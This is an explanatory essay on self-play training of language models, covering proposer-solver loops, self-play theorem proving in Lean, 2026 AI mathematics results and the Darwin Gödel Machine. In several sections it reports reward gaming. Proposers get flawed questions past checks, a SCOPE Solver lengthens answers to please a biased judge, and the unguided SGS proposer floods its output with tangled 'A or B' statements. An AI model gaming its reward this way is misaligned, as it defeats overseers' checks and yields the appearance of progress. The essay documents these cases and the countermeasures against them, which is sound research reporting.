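A proposer can create new tasks forever without giving the solver anything new to learn. Wei Liu, Siya Qi and colleagues looked for this problem in a loop modelled on Absolute Zero. Their paper, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, measures epiplexity, the amount of structure a limited learner can extract from data.

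Their comparisons of different models and tasks gave these results:

- **Proposer.** Stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable structure. The best was a newer Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, which did better than an older one with 14 billion.
- **Size of the solver.** As the solver grew, the measured structure first increased and then decreased. The researchers think the largest solvers memorised the data instead of learning patterns from it.
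- **Kind of task.** Induction tasks contained much more structure than deduction or abduction tasks.

Then they let a model train on its own tasks for several rounds. Epiplexity fluctuated sharply instead of rising, the solver got worse, and the proposer's problems became less varied. In *Absolute Zero*, by contrast, the larger models kept improving on benchmarks. Liu, Qi and colleagues ran only small experiments, though, which they present as diagnostic, not exhaustive.

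They propose three conditions for a loop that keeps going:

1. **Roles of unequal difficulty.** Setting and checking a task should be easier than solving it, so that a model can train a solver better than itself. The improved solver must then be used to update the proposer and verifier, or they will fall behind. The gap also can't be too large, because a problem far beyond the solver looks like noise to it.
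2. **Growing capacity.** A model of fixed size may be unable to store what later rounds have to teach. A fixed limit on the length of its reasoning can also cause failures that have nothing to do with what it has learned, because it runs out of space before reaching an answer.
3. **Seeking outside information.** The loop should look for material that suits the solver's current weaknesses. A fixed collection of documents is not enough, since the model will eventually exhaust it.

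These conditions are reasonable, but no loop in the experiments met all three, so the experiments don't show that meeting them would produce lasting improvement. The researchers also acknowledge that epiplexity is new and has had little validation, and that it can't replace tests of accuracy, since a solver may learn structure that is useless for the task. Their approach to unequal roles currently works only where answers are easy to check. A model that searches for missing information must first detect that it is missing, which is hard.

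### Bringing in documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) directly tested the use of outside information. In this loop from Meta, the same model plays two roles. The Challenger reads a passage from a document and writes a question whose answer comes from the passage, and the Reasoner has to answer without seeing it. Because the Challenger has the passage, it can ask about things the model does not already know.

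For example, one passage gave the sizes of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. Early in training, the Challenger generated a question about the diameter of the Moon. Later it generated one about an alien planet with perfect solar eclipses, which requires reasoning about proportions to find the distance to the planet's star.

The researchers trained four models with SPICE and compared it with their own runs of R-Zero and Absolute Zero. The scores are averages over tests of mathematics and general reasoning:

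| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker, 3 billion | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker, 8 billion | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 32.4 |

SPICE beat its rivals every time, but it differs from them in more than its use of documents. A cleaner test, using the smaller Qwen3 model, removed the documents from SPICE itself. The score rose from 35.8 to 43.9 with documents and to 40.7 without them, so about 60% of the gain remained without documents.

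The Challenger's reward made at least as much difference. SPICE gives the highest reward to questions that the Reasoner answers correctly half the time. With the same documents but Absolute Zero's reward, the score fell from 44.9 to 40.7. With R-Zero's reward, which also peaks at one half, it was 43.6. Documents seem to help, but that benefit can be lost if the questions are too easy or too hard.

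The choice of documents also affected what the model got better at. With only mathematical documents, the model averaged 53.4 in mathematics and 29.8 in general reasoning, compared with 44.4 and 37.0 with only general documents. Whoever chooses the documents therefore still influences the training, even if they write none of the questions.

### Search and open-ended questions

In *Search Self-play*, Lu, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to answer questions using a search engine. The proposer receives an answer, such as a person's name, searches for facts about it, and writes a question that leads to it. The solver must then find the answer by searching.

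A proposer could win this game by writing questions that have no clear answer. To prevent this, the system first gives the solver all the documents that the proposer found and accepts the question only if the solver can answer it from them. The proposer still got flawed questions past this check. If it had found five biographies, it could write "Who was born earliest?", which is easy to answer from those five but meaningless to someone searching all of Wikipedia. Adding four unrelated documents to the ones the solver receives in this check discouraged such questions.

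The model averaged 49.5 on tests of general knowledge without the check, and 60.0 with the check and the unrelated documents. On questions that require combining several facts, its average rose from 36.7 to 41.6.

Training the proposer mattered more here than in Absolute Zero. A Qwen2.5 model improved from 41.5 to 49.5 over seven tests, but only to 44.2 when the proposer stayed fixed. The solver soon succeeded on about 90% of the fixed proposer's questions, and its scores on two of the tests started to fall. In Absolute Zero, even an untrained proposer used the latest version of the model and saw new examples, which may explain the difference.

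*Search Self-play* describes its method as "without supervision" in its title, but takes its answers from public training sets that people compiled. *SearchMaster* (2026) argues that this limits the questions the proposer can ask. *Dr. Zero* (2026) drops the preset answers and lets the proposer write questions from its own searches. Its search agents match or beat ones trained with supervision. But Liu, Qi and colleagues count Dr. Zero among the systems that peak early and then decline, so access to a search engine is apparently not enough to keep a loop improving.

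These loops all need short answers that a program or another model can compare. *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to tasks such as writing a summary or a plan. A Challenger writes a task based on a Wikipedia article, and a frozen copy of the original model uses the same article to write a list of criteria. The Solver searches for information and writes a response, which the frozen copy scores against the list.

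| Starting model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Trained on about 9,000 human-selected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 24.4 | 30.9 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 37.7 | 39.7 | 41.9 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3, 7 billion | 30.7 | 35.8 | 37.9 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

All three models improved in every round, roughly matching the versions trained on human-selected prompts. Each model gained least in the last round, and three rounds are too few to rule out a decline like R-Zero's, since its 4-billion-parameter model also improved for three rounds before declining. Kwan and colleagues also had to block shortcuts. The Challenger wrote generic tasks unrelated to the article unless they were checked for relevance, and without a length penalty the Solver's answers kept getting longer, because the judge tends to score long answers higher.

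SCOPE's judge never improves, and the theory of imperfect verifiers suggests that a loop with such a judge will eventually inherit its errors. Access to the article gives the judge more information than the Solver has, but doesn't make it better at deciding what a good answer should contain. Kwan and colleagues found that the weak point was writing the criteria rather than applying them.

### What "zero data" leaves out

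Several of these systems describe themselves as using zero data or as data-free. They mean that nobody supplied training questions with answers, but other things still came from outside:

| System | What checks the answers | External input besides the pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Python | The interpreter, three kinds of task, one starting program |
| R-Zero | A vote among the model's own answers | Instructions to write competition-style mathematics problems |
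| SPICE | The answer taken from the passage | 20,000 documents from collections that the researchers chose |
| Search Self-Play | The answer supplied at the start | A list of answers, a search tool and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia |
| SCOPE | A frozen copy of the original model | Wikipedia, a search tool and four kinds of task |

The pretrained model is by far the largest external input. SPICE's documents total at most 120 million tokens, while the models it trains had already learned from trillions. Once it starts, R-Zero is the closest to a strictly closed loop, and it has the clearest decline. But it also has the least reliable verifier, so we can't tell from its decline whether a loop with no documents must fail.

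How much self-play helps also depends on the starting model. Absolute Zero added 10.2 points to the score of Qwen's 7-billion-parameter coder model but only 3.2 to that of a Llama model with 8 billion. Training on human-selected problems added only 4.5 points to the same Llama model's score, so the starting model, rather than self-play, probably explains much of the difference. It is unclear whether such training creates abilities or makes better use of ones that pretraining already provided.

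### New abilities, or better use of old ones?

Researchers often study this question with a measure called pass@*k*, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

and the score on a test is the average over its problems. With a large *k*, the measure shows what a model can do at all, however rarely.

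Suppose a test has two problems. Training makes the model much better at problem A, but it can no longer solve problem B:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving A in one attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Chance of solving B in one attempt | 1% | 0% |
| Average with one attempt | 15.5% | 45% |
| Average with 256 attempts | 96% | 50% |

By the usual measure the model has nearly tripled its score, yet it can now solve fewer problems.

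Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than the original models with a few attempts, but the original models overtook them when both had many. This held in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. They concluded that current reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce, whereas learning from a stronger model's solutions could add new ones. Andrew Zhao, who led the work on Absolute Zero, also co-wrote this paper.

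If they are right, pretraining limits how much this kind of self-play can achieve, because there is no stronger model to learn from. That limit could still be far above the model's usual performance. In the example, a perfectly reliable version of the original model would solve both problems every time.

One objection is that when *k* is very large, a model can succeed by guessing. Answers in the AIME, a mathematics competition that these researchers often use as a test, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that picks one at random each time has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked some of the original models' solutions by hand and found valid reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems, so guessing can't explain the whole result.

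Another objection is that the training was too short. *ProRL* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model often succeeded on some puzzles that the original model had failed at every attempt. The gains tended to be largest where the original model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, however, pass@*k* at large *k* stayed flat or fell, much as Yue and colleagues had found.

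Cheng and colleagues (2026) found similarly mixed results. Pass@*k* at large *k* usually fell in mathematics but rose for one model on the BoxNet planning task. So reinforcement learning can probably extend what a model can do, most clearly on tasks that pretraining covered poorly. In mathematics, where these models have already seen a lot of human work, it often reduces the range of problems they can solve.

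Results with Qwen models need particular caution. Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that a Qwen mathematics model improved substantially even when its rewards were random, while models from other families mostly did not. If nearly any training brings out abilities that Qwen models already have, that might help explain how R-Zero could keep improving when half its labels were wrong.

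The benchmark scores for Absolute Zero and R-Zero can't show whether the solver gains abilities that the original model lacked, because they measure how often a single attempt succeeds. Both loops favour problems that the solver can already solve sometimes, but this doesn't necessarily limit it to the original model's abilities. Learning to solve one problem may make a slightly harder one solvable, just as the simpler logic functions in Avida made EQU possible. After enough rounds, the solver could be working on problems that the original model had no hope of solving.

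R-Zero's own figures suggest that it hadn't gone far in that direction. The original model, with no self-play training, correctly answered 44% of the questions that the Challenger wrote in the third round, according to GPT-4o. After three rounds of training, the Solver answered 50.5%. With only 200 questions, chance could account for much of the difference.

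## Self-play in formal mathematics

By R-Zero's third round, more than a third of the answers it was training on were wrong. Formal mathematics has a far more reliable verifier. A person or a model writes a theorem and its proof in a programming language such as Lean, and a program called a proof checker tests whether every step follows from the axioms and the steps before it.

### Why mathematics is the most favourable case

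A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, however long or strange, and a model can submit as many attempts as its computing power allows. The rules of Go determine the winner just as reliably. Unlike Go, where a player can't improve beyond perfect play, mathematics always has more theorems to prove.

A stronger reason than the endless supply of statements is that a prover whose time is limited in advance can't reach the equivalent of perfect play in Hex. A program that tried every possible proof in turn would eventually find any proof that exists. But in the 1930s, logicians showed that no program can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, which means that no computable formula limits how long the search might take. However good a prover becomes, a time limit set in advance will leave some provable statements out of its reach.

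Theorems also follow from their axioms alone, so a prover needs no facts about the world, such as the capital of Australia. The objection that computers cannot create information is therefore weakest in formal mathematics.

The most dramatic use of a proof checker came in November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the points where a certain function equals zero, which determine how accurately mathematicians can estimate the number of primes below a given size. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. Within about a day, volunteers had certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what they confirmed:

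1. The statement of the hypothesis is correct. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors, as dozens of people found.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, according to two independent comparison tools.
4. The proof is valid, according to several checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these checkers also have a mathematical guarantee, which takes set theory for granted, that no invalid proof can pass them.

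Computers can do nearly all of this, but people have to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, which is easy to get wrong. In Lean, for example, the claim that (*n* − 5) + 5 = *n* for every natural number *n* is false, though it looks obvious, because subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0. If *n* is 3, the left side is 5.

A mistranslation like this matters when someone wants a particular problem solved, but it does little harm to a loop that only needs theorems to practise on. The checker rejects every attempt to prove a false statement, and the loop can still practise on a true one even if it differs from the original problem.

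### Minimo and STP

Two earlier systems used self-play with a proof checker. Minimo (2024) started from axioms, with no human theorems or proofs. Its proposer could write only well-formed statements, and its solver looked for proofs using the kind of tree search AlphaZero uses. STP (2025) started from pretrained language models. Its proposer received a theorem, its proof and a lemma (a smaller theorem) used in that proof, and wrote a related theorem. Training favoured theorems that the solver could only just prove.

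Chen and Li (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* that Minimo and STP ran into the same problem. Minimo's conjectures became longer and more complicated instead of deeper, and STP's developers added filters to remove inelegant ones. A proof checker doesn't solve this problem because it accepts any theorem with a valid proof, including pointless ones.

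### How Self-Guided Self-Play works

Luke Bailey, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford University tried to solve this problem by adding a judge of quality. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* describes their system, Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS). Its modest aim is to solve as many problems as possible from a fixed list of hard ones.

The list contained 3,323 problems, from school to undergraduate level, that software had translated into Lean. The researchers had removed problems that existing provers solved easily, that another prover could disprove, or that OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judged impossible.

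The solver, the proposer and the guide all began as copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model with 7 billion parameters that the company DeepSeek had already trained extensively to write Lean proofs. Each round went as follows:

1. For every target problem that the solver had never solved, the proposer wrote a related theorem that should be easier and should help with the target.
2. The solver made eight attempts at every target and every invented problem, and Lean checked them.
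3. The guide rated each invented problem for its relevance to the target and for its clarity.
4. The solver trained on its correct proofs, but only of problems it had solved in at most half of its attempts. The proposer trained to make highly rewarded problems more likely.

The proposer's reward is a product of two scores:

*R* = *R*_solve × *R*_guide

The score *R*_solve is the reward from Absolute Zero, except that it is also 0 for the easiest 30% of problems in the batch. The guide's score is

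*R*_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

Relevance runs from 0 to 5, the complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the problem includes assumptions that it doesn't need. A complexity of 3 or 4 sets the whole score to 0. Three invented problems might earn these rewards, before the system rescales them within the batch:

| Invented problem | Attempts that succeed | *R*_solve | *R*_guide | Reward |
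|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple lemma that directly helps with the target (relevance 4, complexity 0, redundancy 0) | 2 of 8 | 0.75 | 7 | 5.25 |
| Loosely related problem with a needless assumption (2, 1, 1) | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 3 | 2.63 |
| Long, tangled statement on the right topic (3, 4, 0) | 1 of 8 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 |

Without the guide, the tangled statement would have earned more than the useful lemma.

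### What SGS achieved

The main experiment generated more than 6 billion tokens. The researchers counted a target as solved if the solver had proved it at any time during training. SGS stayed ahead throughout of the best of three ordinary reinforcement learning methods, which trained on the targets alone. It took fewer than 80 rounds to pass the ceiling that a fitted curve predicted for ordinary reinforcement learning. The ceiling of SGS's own fitted curve was 7% higher, at 67.1% of the problems. SGS also overtook STP after about a million attempts.

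After 200 rounds, SGS had solved more problems than DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter prover solved with four attempts at each. The comparison favors SGS, because its much smaller model had by then made 1,600 attempts at every problem. But the extra attempts don't fully explain the result, since SGS also did better than sampling many proofs from the original model. The solver's success rate with eight attempts at each problem also rose steadily, so it had become better at proving those problems.

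Ordinary reinforcement learning left 1,346 targets unsolved after 4 million attempts. SGS solved almost 10% of them, about 130 problems, in 8 million attempts. This is reasonable evidence that invented problems can lead to solutions that direct practice misses. It probably overstates the benefit, though, because the researchers selected these targets because ordinary reinforcement learning had failed on them, and a second or longer run of it might have solved a few.

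All these figures are for problems the solver trained on. Lean supplied no proofs, so the solver couldn't copy the answers, but the figures don't measure how much it improved at other mathematics.

### What happens without each part

When the researchers removed the guide, the proposer began to exploit its reward after about 4 million attempts. More than 80% of its problems came to have conclusions of the form "A or B", compared with less than 10% of the target problems, and the average conclusion became nearly ten times as long. Such statements are an easy way to make problems difficult, because the solver has to work out which of many alternatives holds, but it may learn nothing it can use elsewhere.

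Far more of these problems were suitable for training than in the full system, yet the solver proved fewer targets. So the amount of training data, even correct data at a suitable difficulty, is a poor measure of whether a loop is working.

However, the guide had only a small effect on the final result. Without it, the fitted ceiling was 65.5% instead of 67.1%, a gap not much larger than the uncertainty of the fit. The targets mattered much more. When the proposer was given neither the targets nor a guide, it still generated plenty of hard problems, but the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning. Most of the benefit seems to have come from directing the proposer toward problems that people wanted solved.

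Freezing the proposer prevented it from exploiting its reward, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the proposer produced. As the proposer supplied fewer useful problems, training became much like ordinary reinforcement learning. The results were better than with no invented problems, but worse than when the proposer was trained without a guide.

The solver can also cause the loop to stall. When the researchers tried CISPO, a popular training method, the solver's attempts quickly became almost identical. It then tended to solve a problem in all eight attempts or in none, which left the proposer with almost no reward to learn from. The proposer stopped improving, and the system ended up performing about as well as CISPO without any invented problems.

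### Is the ceiling real?

The Stanford researchers fitted the share of problems solved, *R*, with an S-shaped curve:

*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*)

Here *C* is the number of attempts so far, *R*₀ is the starting share, *C*_mid is the midpoint of the climb and *B* sets its steepness. As *C* grows, *C*_mid/*C* shrinks toward zero and the curve approaches its ceiling, *A*. The formula has a ceiling whatever the data look like, so fitting it can only estimate where that ceiling is.

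The estimate was fairly stable, since leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered it by only 1.6%. But a share rising very slowly towards 100% could look similar over a run of this length, as the two curves did for Lenski's bacteria. A fixed list of problems also makes some ceiling inevitable, and that ceiling may be below 100% if the filters missed some false statements. The experiment therefore can't test whether self-play would level off if people kept adding new problems or the system chose its own.

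SGS is also some way from a closed loop. People wrote the original problems behind the targets, and the proposer turned out to need these to stay useful. The guide also reflects human judgement, because during a long trial run the researchers looked for flaws in the invented problems and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalise them. They also trained the guide on 2,048 examples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini to give its scores in the right format.

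That human work may be hard to avoid. The guide was not trained during the main experiment, and the researchers doubt that a fixed guide would be enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of intermediate problem that helps will change as the solver improves. They suggest training the guide on data about which invented problems were soon followed by a solution to the target problem.

### A proof that self-play can grow exponentially

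Chen and Li used mathematics to study when a loop like this could keep proving more theorems forever. They treat theorems as points in a network called the theorem graph. A prover counts as able to prove a theorem if its success rate is at least *p*. Two theorems are linked only if, for every prover of the kind being trained, the chances of proving each differ by at most *p*/2. If *p* is 50%, a prover that succeeds at least half the time on one theorem will succeed at least 25% of the time on any theorem linked to it.

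The loop starts with some theorems whose proofs are already known, and repeats these steps:

1. Train the prover until it can prove all but a small share *ε* of the current theorems.
2. Move from each theorem to a randomly chosen neighbour.
3. Have the prover attempt the neighbours. Its chance is usually at least *p*/2, so a modest number of attempts should find a proof, which a checker confirms.
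4. Make these neighbours the current theorems.

How fast the loop can spread depends on the shape of the graph. The table gives the number of theorems within a certain number of steps of a single starting theorem:

| Steps | Line (2 neighbours each) | Square grid (4 neighbours each) | Branching tree (3 neighbours each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| 5 | 11 | 61 | 94 |
| 10 | 21 | 221 | 3,070 |
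| 20 | 41 | 841 | 3,145,726 |

Only the tree grows exponentially. The grid has more links per theorem, but most of them lead back to theorems already reached. Chen and Li's connectivity condition rules out such graphs. In the simplest case, it requires a constant *κ* such that, for every finite set of theorems,

(total number of links its members have) ≤ *κ* × (number of links leading out of the set)

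A fixed share of the links must therefore lead to theorems the prover doesn't know, however many it already knows. A large square block of the grid doesn't meet this condition because its interior grows faster than its edge. The tree meets it with *κ* = 3.

If this and the other assumptions hold, and *ε* is less than 1/(2*κ*²), Chen and Li prove that after *t* rounds the number of theorems the prover can prove is, with high probability, at least

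a constant × ((1 − *ε*) / (1 − 1/(2*κ*²)))^(2*t*)

For the tree, *ε* has to be below 1/18, or about 5.6%. If *ε* is 1%, the guaranteed number grows by about 10% a round, so it doubles roughly every seven rounds.

### Do the assumptions hold?

The theorem does not establish that real mathematics forms such a graph. Chen and Li's worked example is a ring of theorems about powers of a fixed element *g* in a finite group. Each theorem asserts that some power of *g* equals a given element, and its proof is the exponent. Multiplying the element by *g* raises the exponent by 1, so someone who can solve one case can easily solve the next. The example therefore illustrates well how neighbours can have similar difficulty. But a finite ring can't satisfy the connectivity condition, because no links lead out of the ring as a whole, and even an infinite line would fail.

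The proposer must also be able to find a theorem's neighbours. A language model can try to produce a related theorem, but the result isn't guaranteed to be equally easy for every prover. In SGS, the unguided proposer drifted towards tangled statements. The proof also assumes a random walk with fixed rules, whereas a real proposer's moves depend on its training.

The assumption about training seems the hardest to satisfy forever. It requires the prover to learn each new collection of theorems equally well from the same number of examples, however many rounds have passed. SGS's solver could handle only 8,192 tokens at a time, so the number of statements it could read, and therefore prove, was finite. A developer could keep enlarging the model, but each round would then take more compute.

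Even if every assumption holds, the number of starting examples the loop needs can grow exponentially with the number of rounds, because each round may lose a share *ε* of the examples. With *ε* at 1%, a run of 100 rounds needs up to 2.7 times as many starting examples as it would with no losses, and a run of 1,000 rounds needs up to about 23,000 times as many.

The result is still useful because it shows that a successful loop needs to keep finding new directions just beyond what the prover can already prove. A prover can then go a long way in small steps, but it won't reach an important theorem that no series of small steps leads to.

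### Many theorems, few ideas

Proving exponentially more theorems doesn't necessarily mean knowing more mathematics. Suppose the loop begins with 3 = 3 and each step adds a digit to the sum or removes the last one:

- 3 + 5 = 8
- 3 + 5 + 2 = 10
- 3 + 5 + 2 + 9 = 19

Each sum can be extended in ten ways, so these theorems form a branching tree that satisfies the connectivity condition. Each extra digit hardly changes the difficulty but multiplies the number of theorems by ten. Six more digits give a million sums, and the prover needs only to be able to add.

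Chen and Li recognise the problem, and give increasingly complex arithmetic as an example. They propose a second measure, the number of theorems within a few steps of something the prover can already prove. If two provers can each prove six theorems, but one prover's are all in the same cluster and the other's are spread over two, the second has more theorems within reach. Chen and Li then design a proposer that favours nearby theorems that lead in different directions.

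This should help keep a loop from staying within one small area of mathematics. But the measure still counts theorems, so a prover that can only handle sums could score well because many other sums are nearby. Judging whether a theorem contains a new idea seems to require a further test, such as whether it helps prove other theorems that people care about. SGS's guide attempts a rough version of that judgement.

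### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, is the best-known theorem prover trained on problems written by a model. Its developers described the training in Nature in 2025. The main stage was reinforcement learning on millions of problems that a language model had translated from ordinary mathematical writing into Lean. People had therefore supplied much of the problems' content, while AlphaProof found the proofs.

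For especially hard problems, AlphaProof also trained at the time of use. A language model, the proposer, wrote many variants of the problem, and the prover practised on them before returning to the original. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* notes that the proposer was a frozen version of Google's Gemini, and models its own test of a frozen proposer on this design. A frozen proposer may be good enough for a single problem, since the prover has to solve only that problem before the useful variants run out.

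AlphaProof is clear evidence that training on self-generated proofs and problems can help at a high level, but not that it can work without human mathematics.

### The results of 2026

Much stronger results followed in 2026, but far less is known about how self-generated data contributed to them. In May, a model from OpenAI disproved a conjecture connected with the mathematician Paul Erdős's question of how many pairs of points, among a given number in the plane, can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best, but the model found an infinite family of better ones. OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model, not one trained specifically for mathematics or set up to search through proof strategies. This description does not show how much of its training used problems or solutions written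 by a model.

In August, an unreleased research version of Claude produced a new result about the distribution of prime numbers, according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. Claude had been asked to work on the Riemann hypothesis, and the result was a by-product. Two Anthropic mathematicians examined the work, while a third employee and Claude wrote a version in Lean.

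Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that in September, 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to show that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Mathematicians at OpenAI directed the agents, which ran on a model not available to the public. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers the prize for each Millennium problem.

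This case led to a dispute over whether the model had outside input. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on a rival proof with Alpöge. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI would not say whether the model's training involved user data, which might have included the pair's private prompts. The allegation doesn't establish that the training included those prompts, but if it did, some of the ideas could have come from people working on the same problem.

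OpenAI released 706 further results in October, as Williams (2026) recounts in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the collaboration. Alpöge recalls setting the direction by combining two ideas from a simpler setting and finding the right analogy for the full problem, and says that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The quoted passages describe how the two found the proof, but they don't show whether Claude's training included problems that it or another model had invented.

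The 2026 results therefore should not count as successes for self-play in the way AlphaGo Zero's victories do. The models may have trained mainly on problems that people wrote, and a long search by thousands of agents can generate much new material without changing any model's parameters. Still, the results show that AI systems can now produce important mathematics that no human had written down, so models could in principle learn from more than the human record.

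Williams estimates that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis alone probably contains more Lean code than people have ever written. Developers could train later models on this code, and its correctness would protect them from one cause of model collapse, but it is less certain how much the models would learn. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". A proof that long may contain a few powerful ideas repeated many times, or a vast number of steps that are useful nowhere else.

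Some AI-written proofs have been easier to understand. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through an October proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Experts' explanations of such proofs would be another external input if developers used them for training, possibly a more valuable one than the raw code.

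It is also unclear how far skill at proving theorems carries over to other work. The model behind the Erdős result was a general one, which suggests that broad training can produce mathematical ability, but doesn't show whether practice in mathematics produces broad ability. Williams suggests that models able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding.

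## AI systems that do AI research

A theorem prover that trains on its own proofs changes only its parameters. People still write its training program and decide when to replace it with a bigger model. An AI system that does AI research can take over some of that work by rewriting the software around a model, speeding up its training code, or helping to design its successor. The system tests each change with an experiment and uses the result to guide the next one. The proposer is usually a language model that suggests edits to a program, and the verifier is a measurement, such as a benchmark score or a running time.

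Researchers call this recursive self-improvement if each improvement makes the system better at producing the next one. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), some companies apply the term to any feedback from AI on how to improve a model, while others apply it only to a fully autonomous process.

A system can improve itself many times without meeting the stricter condition. Suppose the first improvement adds 10 points to some score, and each later one is a fixed multiple of the one before:

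| Size of each improvement compared with the last | Total gain after 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times | 34 | 45 | 49 |
| The same | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| 1.2 times | 74 | 260 | 1,867 |

In the first row, the total never passes 50, however long the loop runs. Forecasts of an explosion in AI capability can come true only if a pattern like the one in the last row continues for a long time. A large rise in a system's score is therefore weak evidence for these forecasts unless the later versions were also better at making improvements.

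### Is the result of an experiment self-generated?

When an AI system runs AI experiments, it only partly generates the resulting data itself. It chooses the experiment and writes the code, but the result also depends on things it didn't produce. A reasoner with enough time could work out from the code alone whether a program sorts a list correctly. But how long the program takes also depends on the chip it runs on, and a newly trained model's loss depends on the human-written text it has to predict. Measuring these gives the system information about the world that it couldn't get just by reasoning about the code.

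The data processing inequality limits what anyone can compute from a fixed set of data, but a research loop that runs real hardware adds new data with each measurement. The loop is therefore not closed in the strict sense, and the argument that computation can't create information doesn't limit what it can learn. It still learns only about a narrow subject, though, since even a million timings of a chip contain no information about, for example, medicine.

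Measurements also take time and money. AlphaGo Zero finished about 19 games every second, each scored by the rules of Go, whereas the research systems described below needed hours to evaluate a single change to themselves.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are infeasible for realistic changes, such as giving a coding program a new search tool. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test.

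Each agent in their system consists of a language model and the Python code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The model stays frozen, and only the code changes. One round goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature, and writes it into a copy of its code.
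3. The system tests the new agent on ten coding problems, and on more if it does well.
4. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The first agent could run commands and could view or overwrite whole files, but little else. After 80 rounds, its descendants could view selected lines, replace a specific piece of text, make several attempts at a problem, and ask a second model to pick the best attempt. The table shows the share of problems solved on two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench and Polyglot:

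| Test | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Polyglot, with the agent that evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, with the agent that evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench, with a newer model in place of the original | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The last three rows suggest that most of the changes were useful beyond the exact test used to select them, though the agent that evolved on Polyglot gained little on SWE-bench. Selection still inflated the best agent's score, which was 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot problems that the system used to choose among agents, compared with 30.7% on the full set.

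When the researchers removed the archive and kept only the latest working agent, the system made very little progress on SWE-bench. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents. Similarly, the path to the equals function in Avida included a mutation that cut fitness by more than half.

There is indirect but fairly good evidence that the later agents were better at making improvements. In one comparison, the original agent wrote every modification, however good its descendants had become. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, while the full system kept improving, so having improved agents write the changes apparently helped. But the original agent was deliberately crude. It could only overwrite whole files, which made it bad at editing its own code, and a system may be able to benefit from fixing that only once.

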